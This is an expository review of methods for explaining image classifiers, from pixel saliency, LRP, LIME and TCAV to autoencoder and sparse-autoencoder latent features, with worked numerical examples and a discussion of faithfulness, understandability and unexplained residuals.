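# Explaining image classifiers with features learned by autoencoders, and whether people understand those features

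## Pixels, image parts, named concepts and learned features as units of explanation

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class it can recognise. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so that class $k$, with logit $f_k$, has probability $e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, though its lead may be very small. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on one photograph, and the top three classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21).

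None of these numbers explains the classifier's output. The usual way to explain it is to divide the classifier's score among units of some kind, such as pixels, and call each unit's share its relevance. Researchers have tried pixels, image regions, concepts that people name in advance, and the latent features of an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a code and rebuilds the data from that code. Latent features are appealing because they might match the properties people talk about, such as an ear or a hair style, without anyone having to list those properties first.

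This section compares all four units using a photograph that a classifier labels "fox", an example from *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2020). A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the classifier called this photograph a fox. A global explanation covers the whole class, such as what makes the classifier call photographs foxes. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example of a local question: why did this patient receive this diagnosis? Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal globally and hardly at all in a particular case, or the reverse. If a log hides the fox's tail, the tail contributes nothing to this decision, however much tails matter for foxes in general.

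### Pixels

The simplest pixel explanation is a gradient. It measures how fast the fox logit changes as one pixel gets brighter, $\partial f_{\text{fox}}/\partial x_{a,b}$ for the pixel at position $(a,b)$, and a picture of these values is a saliency map. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, went about it differently. Their method, LRP for short, splits up the score that the classifier actually gave. It starts with the whole score at the output and passes it backwards through the network, keeping the total the same at every layer:

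$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_{i}R_i^{(l+1)}=\sum_{i}R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_{d}R_d^{(1)}$$

The last sum runs over the pixels. In the basic rule, a neuron $k$ hands its relevance back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$. Suppose a neuron with relevance 6 received 3 from one input and −1 from another. The inputs then get relevances of 9 and −3, which add up to 6. Positive relevance at a pixel counts as evidence for "fox" and negative relevance as evidence against it.

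LRP needs access to the inside of the network, but it needs no labels for individual pixels and works on a classifier that someone else has trained. Its conservation rule does not determine a unique map, though. Bach and colleagues construct a method that satisfies the rule but gives every pixel the same sign as the overall score, so that nothing in a fox picture could count against "fox". They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints, and different algorithms that meet them can produce different maps of the same decision.

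Pixels come with the image format, so nobody has to choose them. But the pixel in row 80, column 120 may lie on a fox's ear in one photograph and on snow in another. So anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about foxes in general has to go through the saliency maps one by one, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) observe in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

Even a single heat map shows where a classifier found evidence without showing what the evidence was, a complaint that led researchers to look for larger units. If the map highlights the fox's left ear, the classifier may have responded to the pointed shape, the orange colour, the texture of the fur or some mixture, and the map could look the same in each case. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) give a real example in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*.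 For a bird that a network identified as a Northern Flicker, the heat map highlights the black eye and the red stripe on the head, but the user still cannot tell whether colour or shape was decisive. Users have to work that out themselves, which Apicella and colleagues call a "significant interpretive burden".

Saliency maps sometimes fail to convey even where the important evidence is. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and inferred from accuracy on caption-free pictures whether a network relied on the image or the caption. They showed saliency maps to 50 crowd workers, who rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Because the caption sits in its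 own strip at the bottom, they only had to tell one place from another, not colour from shape. The experiment cannot show whether people misread good maps or the maps were wrong.

### Regions

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces pixels with superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A segmentation algorithm first cuts the fox photograph into such patches. LIME then makes many copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the probability of "fox" for every copy. Finally it fits a simple linear model $g(z')=w\cdot z'$ to the results, where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches stayed visible. The fit minimises

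$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the probability for copy $z$ and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. The weight on each patch is its importance. The default settings, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), are 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, a small sample from about a quadrillion possible combinations.

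LIME does not use the classifier's internals, which makes it widely applicable but also draws the main objection to it. Its explanation comes from a linear model that stands in for the classifier, and Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2020) argue in *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* that nothing ensures this model reflects the real grounds for a particular decision. Ribeiro and colleagues accept part of this objection. They acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the photograph, and they suggest estimating how well the linear model fits and showing the user that estimate.

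Superpixels need no labels, but each belongs to only one picture. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes that even their number depends on the image and the choice of algorithm. No "ear" patch recurs from one fox to the next, which Apicella and colleagues see as a limit on comparing explanations. Greying out an ear also removes its shape, colour and texture together, so the "what" problem remains. Some behaviour cannot be explained by regions at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which regions cannot explain because the tone is in every patch.

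### Named concepts

An analyst who suspects that the classifier relies on pointed ears can test that idea directly with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method Kim and colleagues introduced. The analyst collects pictures that show pointed ears and a second set of random pictures, runs both through the classifier, and records the activations at some intermediate layer, meaning the numbers that its neurons put out. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, is the concept activation vector. For each fox picture $x$ with activations $a(x)$, the directional derivative

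$$S(x)=\nabla f_{\text{fox}}\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

is positive if a small push towards "pointed ears" raises the fox logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of fox pictures for which $S(x)>0$, so it is a global explanation. A random set of pictures also yields some vector, and to guard against this Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The example sets can be small. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than other tested concepts to the class "dumbbell".

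A concept bank is a collection of such concepts prepared before anyone examines the classifier. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, built one with 170 concepts, by default using 100 pictures that show each concept and 100 that lack it. The concepts include objects (mirror), settings (snow), textures (stripes) and image qualities (blurriness). They dropped two concepts because a linear classifier could not recognise them in new pictures with at least 70% accuracy. The same bank applies to every image, and other researchers can reuse it.

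A concept's name can mislead, because the example pictures define the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives the example of a set in which basketballs happen to be the only orange objects, so the vector for "basketball" may represent orange. TCAV also cannot find a concept that nobody has supplied. If the fox classifier relies on a watermark that a wildlife photographer puts on every picture, TCAV will miss it when the concept bank has no watermarks.

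*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the example sets. The analyst types a phrase describing a concept, and a vision-language model, which matches text to images, finds images that fit the phrase and the patches where the concept appears. The method then hides those patches and measures the concept's importance by how much the classifier's predicted probability drops. Someone still has to think of the phrase, and the concept must appear in a specific part of the image that can be hidden, which rules out lighting, for example.

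### Latent features

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder $E$ turns an input $x$ into a code $h$, and the decoder $D$ turns the code back into an approximation of the input. What the decoder fails to rebuild is the residual:

$$h=E(x),\qquad r=x-D(h)$$

A latent feature is one number in $h$ together with what changing that number does to the output. Raising that number might lengthen the ears of the fox in the reconstructed image, or it might darken the whole image. Training the autoencoder requires no labels because the target is the input itself.

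A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a condition on the codes. Its encoder gives each image a small cloud of possible codes, $q(h\mid x)$, and training keeps these clouds close to a chosen probability distribution, usually the standard bell curve. In a common form the quantity to minimise is

$$\lVert x-D(h)\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(h\mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\bigr)$$

where KL measures how far one distribution lies from another and $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts. The hope is for disentanglement, with each latent feature following one factor such as size or position.

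A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually works on a network's internal activations instead of on pictures. Single neurons are poor units because many respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons. An SAE therefore has a code much longer than its input, with a penalty that keeps most of the code at zero, as *ESSI* (2026) describes. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, expands activation vectors $a$ of 768 numbers from an aircraft classifier into codes $z$ of 8,192:

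$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\mathrm{MSE}(\hat a,a)+\lambda\,\mathrm{mean}(|z|)$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity in $z$. Sharma sets $\lambda=0.01$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are called atoms and together form a dictionary. The SAE rebuilds every activation vector as a weighted sum of a few atoms plus a constant. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that a concept bank can take the same mathematical form, a list of directions with non-negative weights. The directions in a concept bank come from people's labels, whereas an SAE learns its directions from the data.

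Sharma contrasts learned features, which can recur across images, with importance scores for the pixels of a single prediction. Feature 312 is the same feature in every fox photograph, as long as the encoder stays the same. But the feature has no name, so people have to work out what it represents after the analysis, whereas TCAV requires them to define a concept such as "pointed ears" and find pictures of it beforehand.

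| Unit | Who or what chooses it | Labels | Comparison across images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image format | None | By position only, and positions show different things |
| Region (LIME) | A segmentation algorithm, separately for each image | None | Poor, since each image has its own regions |
| Named concept (TCAV) | The analyst | Example pictures for each concept | Good, for the concepts in the bank |
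| Latent feature | Training, given the analyst's choice of data and network | None for training; people interpret the features later | Good, with the same encoder |

### The hypothesis and its three questions

The word "salient" is confusing in this literature because it has two meanings. In "saliency map" it means important to the model. Apicella and colleagues use "perceptually salient" for parts that strike the human eye, such as a fox's tail, nose and ears. A white-tipped tail may have no effect on the classifier even if everyone who looks at the photograph notices it, and the classification may depend instead on a patch of snow that they all overlook.

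*Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework that computes the relevance of an autoencoder's latent features to a separate classifier. Its hypothesis is that some autoencoders could extract "more salient and understandable input properties" than raw low-level features such as pixels, where "understandable" means understandable to people. The paper calls these properties middle-level features, which are larger than a pixel but smaller than a whole image or class. The hypothesis is cautious ("some", "could") and serves as a starting point for the method. Readers can easily take it to claim more than it does, because it is close to three separate questions that are easily confused.

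Understandability is whether people can recognise what a learned feature represents, describe it, or predict which new pictures will activate it. It concerns only people and features, so researchers can study it without a classifier.

An explanation is faithful if the classifier actually uses the features it cites. Ribeiro and colleagues already treated faithfulness as a separate requirement from interpretability, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise asks for explanations that people can interpret and controlled experiments can test. A familiar concept name, such as "smiling" or "blond hair", is no evidence that the concept's score is right. When Tokas and colleagues masked such concepts in pictures and measured the effect on six classifiers, TCAV's ranking of the concepts agreed only weakly with the result, with rank correlations between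 0.03 and 0.32. Their own method reached 0.26 to 0.62, but it also works by masking, which gives it an advantage on this test. The low correlations do not prove TCAV wrong, because hiding a concept completely and nudging activations towards it are different interventions. In the caption experiment of Kim and colleagues, which used far fewer concepts, TCAV scores closely matched the networks' reliance on image or caption.

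The third question is whether the explanation helps people understand the classifier. For example, it might help them predict the next decision or notice that the model relies on snow. Doing well on the other two questions does not guarantee this. A user may recognise every feature in a faithful list of forty and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do with a fox on a beach.

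## How autoencoders trained on images explain a separate classifier

The hypothesis about middle-level features comes from a group at the University of Naples Federico II that includes Andrea Apicella, Francesco Isgrò and Roberto Prevete. In the group's papers from 2019 to 2022, the features come from images alone, without using the classifier being explained, so the group needed a way to connect the features to the classifier's decision. It first searched for a few features that would lead the classifier to the same answer. Later it joined a decoder to the classifier and traced the score back through both.

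### A search through a dictionary of parts

Some methods explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "fox" by showing a prototype, an image of a typical fox. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2019) objected in *Explaining classification systems using sparse dictionaries* that this amounts to saying "because it looks like this". The user still has to work out which parts of the prototype match which parts of the photograph. Apicella and colleagues wanted explanations made of a few local parts that a person would recognise.

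In 2020 Apicella and colleagues published a fuller version with three roles. The Oracle is the classifier, the Interrogator is the person who asks for an explanation, and the Mediator is the program that builds one. The Mediator can run the Oracle on any image and read the class probabilities, but it has no access to the Oracle's internals.

The parts come from non-negative matrix factorisation. Write each training image as a column of numbers and put the columns side by side in a matrix $X$. The algorithm looks for two matrices with no negative entries whose product comes close to $X$:

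$$X\approx VH,\qquad V\ge 0,\quad H\ge 0$$

The columns of $V$ are the atoms, and each column of $H$ is the code for one image, which specifies how much of each atom to add. Since no entry of $V$ or $H$ is negative, no atom can cancel part of another, and every reconstruction is a sum of parts. Additional constraints keep the atoms small and the codes sparse. The dictionary $V$ acts as a decoder. There is no encoder network, so finding the code for a new image requires solving a small optimisation problem.

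The explanation is also a code, but one chosen with the Oracle's answer in mind. For an image $x$ that the Oracle assigned to class $\hat c$, the Mediator looks for

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\ge 0}\;\log\Pr(\hat c\mid Vh)-\lambda_1\lVert Vh-x\rVert^2+\lambda_2 S(h)$$

The first term rewards a code if the Oracle detects class $\hat c$ in the picture the code produces, $Vh$. The second penalises pictures that differ from the original, and $S$ rewards codes that use few atoms. The 2020 paper has a plus sign before the distance term, in both its equations and its pseudocode. A plus would reward pictures for differing from the input, but the accompanying text says the term keeps them close to it. The form above corrects this to a minus sign, as in the 2019 paper.

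The search starts from a random code. Each step uses gradient ascent to increase the first two terms, then projects the result onto the nearest sparse, non-negative code. The search also adjusts the weights as it runs, decreasing $\lambda_1$ by 1% when the objective has almost stopped changing and increasing it by 1% otherwise, with $\lambda_2=1-\lambda_1$. The ascent step needs the gradient of the Oracle's probability. A Mediator that really had no access to the network would have to estimate that gradient by trying many slightly different codes.

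Apicella and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which both contain 28-by-28-pixel grey images in ten classes. The Oracle was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network that reached 98.86% accuracy on the digits and 91.43% on the clothes. The group reduced a dictionary of 200 atoms to 25 dissimilar ones, and used the five with the largest code values as the explanation. For a 4, these included a horizontal and a vertical line, and for a 5, a curve on the right and a straight line at the top. For a jumper, the atoms with the largest code values showed a pair of long sleeves and the body of the garment. When the group used a dictionary with very little sparsity, no code value stood out, so they could not pick atoms for an explanation.

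### Why a 4 and not a 9

People often want to know why the classifier chose one class over another. The Mediator handles such contrastive questions by running the search twice on the same image, once for the class the Oracle chose and once for the rival class $\bar c$:

$$h_{\bar c}=\arg\max_{h\ge 0}\;\log\Pr(\bar c\mid Vh)-\lambda_1\lVert Vh-x\rVert^2+\lambda_2 S(h)$$

(The printed formula has a second error, $Vh+x$ instead of $Vh-x$.) The user then compares the two sets of atoms. For a handwritten 4, the first search returns lines that cross. The second search, aimed at 9, adds a horizontal line at the top that helps close the loop. On this account, the image is a 4 and not a 9 because it lacks the closed loop. Likewise, a 6 is not an 8 because it has no upper circle and no crossing in the middle, and a T-shirt is not a jumper because its sleeves are short.

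Other comparisons are less informative to the user. The atoms for "boot" and "jumper" have nothing in common, which shows only that boots and jumpers look different. For a sneaker that might have been a sandal, both lists have the same leading atoms in a different order, and the authors infer the difference from that order. A user would have to know that small changes in rank are meaningful, and whether they are depends on how stable the search is.

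### What the search can and cannot show

A successful search shows that some combination of atoms would be enough for the Oracle to output "4", but not that the Oracle relied on those atoms when it classified the original image. Suppose a classifier labels a digit as a 4 if it detects either a crossing or a long vertical stroke. When an image has both, the sparsity term favours a code that contains only one of them, so the explanation omits the other. The search also tests the Oracle on $Vh$, a reconstruction from a few atoms, and the Oracle may have based its original decision on a detail that no atom can reproduce.

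Apicella and colleagues treat the code value $h_i$ as the importance of atom $i$, but an atom can get a large value either by raising the probability of the class or just by covering much of the image, which reduces the distance to $x$. The atoms with the largest values for a boot outline a shoe, but a search that only reconstructed the image, without using the Oracle, would probably choose shoe-shaped atoms too.

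The contrastive version is less vulnerable to this problem. Both searches use the same image and the same dictionary, so an atom that appears in only one of the two lists probably appears because of the target class. However, the searches start from random codes, and two searches can give different results only because they started from different codes.

By October 2020, Apicella and colleagues were making a similar criticism of their own search. In *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features*, they class it as a black-box method and apply to it the doubt they raise about LIME. They add that several of its settings can affect how reliable its results are.

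### Stacking the decoder on the classifier

Their remedy was to follow the score through the classifier itself. The October 2020 paper does this with LRP and with decoders built from regions or dictionaries. In 2022 Apicella and colleagues extended the idea to any autoencoder and any relevance method that can run backwards through both the decoder and the classifier. For a classifier $M$ and a photograph $x$, the procedure has three steps:

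1. The program encodes the photograph as $h=E(x)$ and stores the residual, $r=x-D(h)$.
2. It places the decoder in front of the classifier and adds the stored residual between them. The result is one longer network, $DM(u)=M(D(u)+r)$, whose input is a code $u$.
3. The relevance method starts from the class score and works back through $M$ to the pixels, then through $D$ to the numbers in $h$.

When $u=h$, the classifier receives $D(h)+r$, which is exactly $x$. The explanation therefore concerns the classifier's decision on the original input, whereas the dictionary search had to explain decisions on reconstructions. However, this method requires access to the inside of the network.

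The residual $r$ has to stay fixed in step 2. The 2022 pseudocode defines it as a function of the code, $x-D(h)$. If it changed with the code, the sum would equal $x$ for every code, and no latent feature could affect the score. The implementation avoids this by storing $r$ as the constant biases of a layer whose weights are all zero.

A linear classifier with four pixels shows how the score divides. Let the weights be $w=(2,1,-1,1)$ and the image $x=(3,1,2,0)$, so that the score is $6+1-2+0=5$. The dictionary has two atoms, $v_1=(1,0,1,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1,0,1)$, and the encoder returns the code $(2,1)$. The decoder then produces $(2,1,2,1)$, and the residual is $(1,0,0,-1)$. The score splits into

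$$w\cdot x=\underbrace{2\,(w\cdot v_1)}_{2}+\underbrace{1\,(w\cdot v_2)}_{2}+\underbrace{w\cdot r}_{1}=5$$

Each atom accounts for 2 points. The last point belongs to the residual, and no feature names it.

These shares depend on the encoder as well as on the classifier. The code $(2.5,\,0.5)$ rebuilds the same image with a smaller squared error and gives shares of 2.5, 1 and 1.5. In this example, the better reconstruction leaves more of the score unexplained because the encoder is trained to match pixels, regardless of how heavily the classifier weights them.

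The totals also depend on the relevance method, even when the classifier, image and code stay the same. The fourth pixel is black because atom 2 adds 1 there and the residual subtracts it. The split above credits atom 2 with 1 point for this pixel and the residual with −1. LRP first gives each pixel its own relevance, here $(6,1,-2,0)$, and then divides it among the atoms and residual that produced the pixel. For the black pixel, the basic rule would divide zero by zero. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, as the one in *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) does. Both shares for that pixel then become zero, and the totals change to 2 for atom 1, 1 for atom 2 and 2 for the residual.

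### The share that no feature names

The 2022 algorithm returns a relevance score for each latent feature but none for the residual. This omission is harmless with segments, because a set of regions that covers the image reconstructs it perfectly. But a VAE that describes a face in ten numbers can hardly reproduce skin texture or single strands of hair, and whatever it misses still reaches the classifier through the residual $r$. If the classifier relies on that detail, the ten relevance scores may account for only a small part of the decision, and the user cannot tell. Reporting the residual's share alongside the other scores would fix this, at least for relevance rules that compute one.

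De Mijolla and his co-authors dealt with the residual by leaving it out. de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, explain a classifier with Shapley values, a way of dividing a team's earnings among its players. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds on joining the team, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Here the players are latent features, and a set $S$ of them earns

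$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[f_y\bigl(D(z_S(x)\sqcup z_{\bar S}(x'))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The program keeps the features in $S$ from the image $x$, takes the rest from a randomly chosen image $x'$, decodes the mixture, and records the probability $f_y$ that the classifier gives to class $y$. The value of $S$ is the average of this probability over many images $x'$. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals, but it explains the classifier's response to the reconstruction rather than to the original image. In the four-pixel example, it explains a score of 4, although the original image scored 5. If the decoder is blurry, the classifier might even give the reconstruction a different label.

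They checked the method where they knew the right answer. Their test classifier was a hand-written rule that counts white pixels in the top half of an image containing a single simple shape. A VAE trained without labels supplied the features. Across the data, the Shapley values went mainly to vertical position and size, while shape, rotation and horizontal position received little, as the rule implies. In one image a large shape sat entirely in the bottom half. Vertical position got most of the credit for the answer "no white pixels", and size got a negative value, since a large shape would usually point to another class. A heat map cannot make that distinction, because size and shape occupy the same pixels. (Apicella and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no other study that reports explanations in terms of latent variables, but this one had appeared in 2020.)

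A transform that loses no information leaves no residual. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) uses the same stacking method with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves and has an exact inverse. The method places the inverse transform in front of the classifier and runs LRP back to the waves, so the whole score is divided among frequencies. But few exactly invertible transforms produce features like ears or hairstyles. Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) argue in *Latent SHAP* that useful descriptions usually cannot be invertible, because abstraction maps many different inputs to the same description, such as "smiling, with earrings".

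Their own method needs only a one-way function from images to descriptions, with no decoder to generate images. To estimate the classifier's response to a combination of attributes, it runs the classifier on images with similar attributes and averages the results, weighted by similarity. The estimate will be poor if these images differ from the image being explained in some way that the attributes do not describe.

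*Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) keeps the decoder but, like LIME, uses a simpler predictor in place of the classifier. Its program generates codes close to the image's code, decodes them, uses the classifier to label each decoded image, and fits the simpler predictor to the results. The classifier receives only decoded images, so the residual is missing here as well.

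### Three decoders and what they found

The 2022 paper tests the framework with three kinds of decoder, all attached to VGG16, a large convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The first kind uses a flat segmentation of the photograph into regions, as LIME does. Each region becomes a picture $v_i$ that is black everywhere else. The photograph is the sum of these pictures, so the code is a string of ones, and the decoder is a single layer whose weights are the pictures $v_i$.

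The program builds a new decoder for each photograph, with nothing learned, and the encoder returns ones whatever the photograph shows. No feature recurs from one fox photograph to the next, which is the limitation the group had pointed out in LIME. The results are also closer to an ordinary heat map than the word "autoencoder" suggests. Each pixel belongs to exactly one region, so the basic LRP rule assigns all of a pixel's relevance to that region, and a region's relevance is the sum of the LRP heat map inside it. In the four-pixel example, a region made of pixels 1 and 3 would receive $6-2=4$ and the other region 1. Adding up the map by region may well make it easier to read, but any mistakes in the map remain.

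A second decoder arranges the regions in three levels, from coarse to fine. The segmentation algorithm keeps every coarse outline at the finer levels, so each large region is a union of smaller ones. The decoder has a layer for each level, and relevance adds up in the same way from the finest regions to the coarsest. The program picks the most relevant large region, then the most relevant piece within it, and so on.

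Apicella and colleagues used this to examine two mistakes by VGG16. In the first, it labelled a dog a poodle, although the dog was plainly another breed. The relevant regions highlighted a wig on the dog's head, and they concluded that the wig had probably misled the classifier. In the second, VGG16 labelled a cat a bow tie. The cat's head was close to the neck of a shirt and the rest of its body was out of sight, and they suggest that the shape and position of the head could be responsible. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the first is stronger, because a region can single out a wig but can't separate the shape of a head from its position when both belong to the same patch of pixels. Showing VGG16 the dog without the wig would directly test the first explanation.

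A companion paper by Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, *Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features*, applied the same kind of decoder to photographs of birds and cars. For a bald eagle, the coarse level picked out the head and the finer level the plumage and beak. For a flamingo, the body ranked first and the sky second, and within the body the S-shaped neck mattered most. The sky also ranked second for a pelican. If the relevance scores are right, VGG16 was using the background, which is easy to see here because the explanation uses large units that people can recognise, such as the sky.

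Elsewhere, the group favours explanations that look sensible. In the October 2020 paper, they ran LIME and their own method on the same photographs and preferred theirs in several cases because it was closer to what a person would expect. It highlighted the parts of a hummingbird and left out the twigs behind it. In a picture of a Bedlington terrier with people in view, it highlighted the dog's face. But the group also warns in that paper that a classifier may base its answer on some detail of the background. An explanation that matches people's expectations could therefore be wrong in the cases where a user most needs it. The group also made numerical comparisons, in which they deleted features in order of relevance and measured how far the class probability fell. These are better evidence of whether an explanation is correct than its match with expectations.

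Unlike regions, dictionary atoms recur across images. The October 2020 paper stacked a dictionary decoder on a network that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. The network was 94% accurate on JAFFE, a small collection of such photographs. As in the later framework, the decoder's biases held the reconstruction error. For faces that the network labelled "surprise", the leading atoms showed an open mouth and the eyes, and for "happy" they showed a smile. The authors found that their older search chose more confused atoms for the same faces. They used a simple collection because learning dictionaries from large ones takes a lot of computation.

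The third decoder in the 2022 paper is the only one of its three with learned latent features. The group trained a β-VAE with a high value of β and a ten-number code on part of a collection of face photographs from Aberdeen. They also retrained VGG16 to label the faces male or female. For each face, they computed the relevance of the ten numbers, then decoded a series of images while varying only the two most relevant. The changes seemed to affect hair length and style, which the group considers relevant to the decision.

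This modest result is the closest to the hypothesis. A person has to look at a row of altered faces and name what differs. If the jaw changes a little along with the hair, "hair length" describes only part of the change. The faces are also decoded images without the residual, whereas the relevance scores describe a network that adds it back. If the group had added the stored residual to each altered face, the fine strands of the original hairstyle would have stayed in place while the decoder shortened the hair around them.

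### The case for features that ignore the classifier

Other researchers extract concepts from the classifier's own activations. According to the companion paper on birds and cars, this creates an "unsafe short-circuit", because the concepts used to explain the classifier then depend on it. An unreliable classifier could yield false concepts, which look meaningful to people but reflect the classifier's confusions. An autoencoder trained only on images cannot pick up those confusions. Because it is independent of the classifier, the same features can also explain several classifiers, and one decision can be explained in different ways, such as by regions for one user and by hair length for another.

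The short-circuit argument is stronger on understandability than on faithfulness. Suppose a classifier has merged foxes and snow into a single internal pattern. A method that reads the classifier's activations might present "fox on snow" as one concept. This describes the classifier correctly, even though it is false of foxes, and it may be exactly what the user needs to know. An autoencoder that separates the animal from the background would describe the world more accurately, but it would be a less accurate description of the classifier, which merges the two.

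The main objection to independent features is that they may miss what the classifier uses. De Mijolla and colleagues found an example when they compared two classifiers of small photographs, one of them trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes. Shapley values computed on features from the Fourier transform showed that the ordinary classifier depended on high frequencies, meaning fine detail that people barely notice, while the resistant one used mainly large-scale structure. A barely visible adversarial change switched the ordinary classifier's answer from "horse" to "ship", and the explanation attributed the mistake to high frequencies. Middle-level features would not include this detail, and in the Naples framework its influence would end up in the residual.

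The Fourier transform is also independent of the classifier, yet it revealed the problem because it keeps everything in the image, including whatever the classifier uses. Its waves are harder for people to recognise than ears, however. An encoder that is trained independently of the classifier and must discard most of an image may lose what the classifier relies on, because nothing in its training favours keeping that information. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) addresses this by training some of the latent features to influence the classifier's output.

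Features can also be present but badly separated. In a VAE that de Mijolla and colleagues used for handwritten digits, one latent feature mixed stroke thickness with the size of the hole, and another mixed sevens with nines. They were explaining a rule that detects holes, and they report that this mixing can slightly corrupt the explanation. If the first feature were labeled "stroke thickness", its relevance score would partly reflect hole size.

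In practice, the autoencoder is also not completely independent of the classifier. The 2020 dictionary paper says that, outside some special domains, the images used to build the dictionary should overlap somewhat with the classifier's training images. An autoencoder trained on studio portraits would have few useful features for holiday snapshots. If the two collections share a bias, such as foxes that always appear on snow, the autoencoder may merge fox and snow for the same reason the classifier does, even though it was trained without the classifier.

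The later *Towards a general framework for improving the performance of classifiers* (2024) reverses the order by first computing explanations of a trained classifier and then compressing them with an autoencoder. Another network learns to predict the compressed explanation from the input, and a simple second classifier combines this prediction with the original classifier's output. The aim is higher accuracy, so people no longer need to understand the latent features.

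None of the Naples papers that aim at human understanding tested the explanations with users. The 2019 paper announced a plan to study how people perceive and interpret them. The 2020 paper set out to show by experiment that its dictionaries were understandable, but acknowledged that no standard criterion exists and that one person may understand an atom that another does not. Its evidence is captions, such as "a central circle" for the atoms of a 6, which the authors wrote themselves, knowing which digit the atoms came from.

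## How autoencoders tied to the classifier explain its decisions

An autoencoder trained only on images may discard information the classifier relies on. Researchers have tried to reduce that risk by involving the classifier in training. Some train a VAE so that a few of its latent features change the classifier's output. Others build a new classifier whose scores are sums over an autoencoder's features, or train an SAE on the internal activations of an existing classifier. These methods help make explanations faithful to the classifier, but people may still not understand the features that matter to it.

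### Latent features that change the output

Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, divide a VAE's code into two groups of numbers. Those in $\alpha$ should change the classifier's output, and those in $\beta$ should describe everything else about the image. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight in the VAE's training objective.) Training looks for the decoder $D$ that maximises

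$$I(\alpha;Y)+\lambda\cdot\text{Fit}\bigl(D(\alpha,\beta),\,X\bigr)$$

where $Y$ is the class that the classifier gives to the decoded image, and Fit measures how closely the decoded images resemble the real images $X$. The first term is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing $\alpha$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(\alpha;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid\alpha)$$

Suppose the decoder generates threes and eights equally often. The mutual information between $\alpha$ and the classifier's output is one bit if $\alpha$ determines which of the two digits the classifier outputs, and zero if $\alpha$ has no effect on the output.

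The program draws $\alpha$ and $\beta$ independently, decodes them into an image and passes it to the classifier, so $\alpha$ can be associated with the output only by affecting it. Mutual information between $\alpha$ and the output is therefore evidence of influence here, although in general it can arise without any. The method needs the classifier's probabilities and their gradients, but no labels for attributes such as "closed loop".

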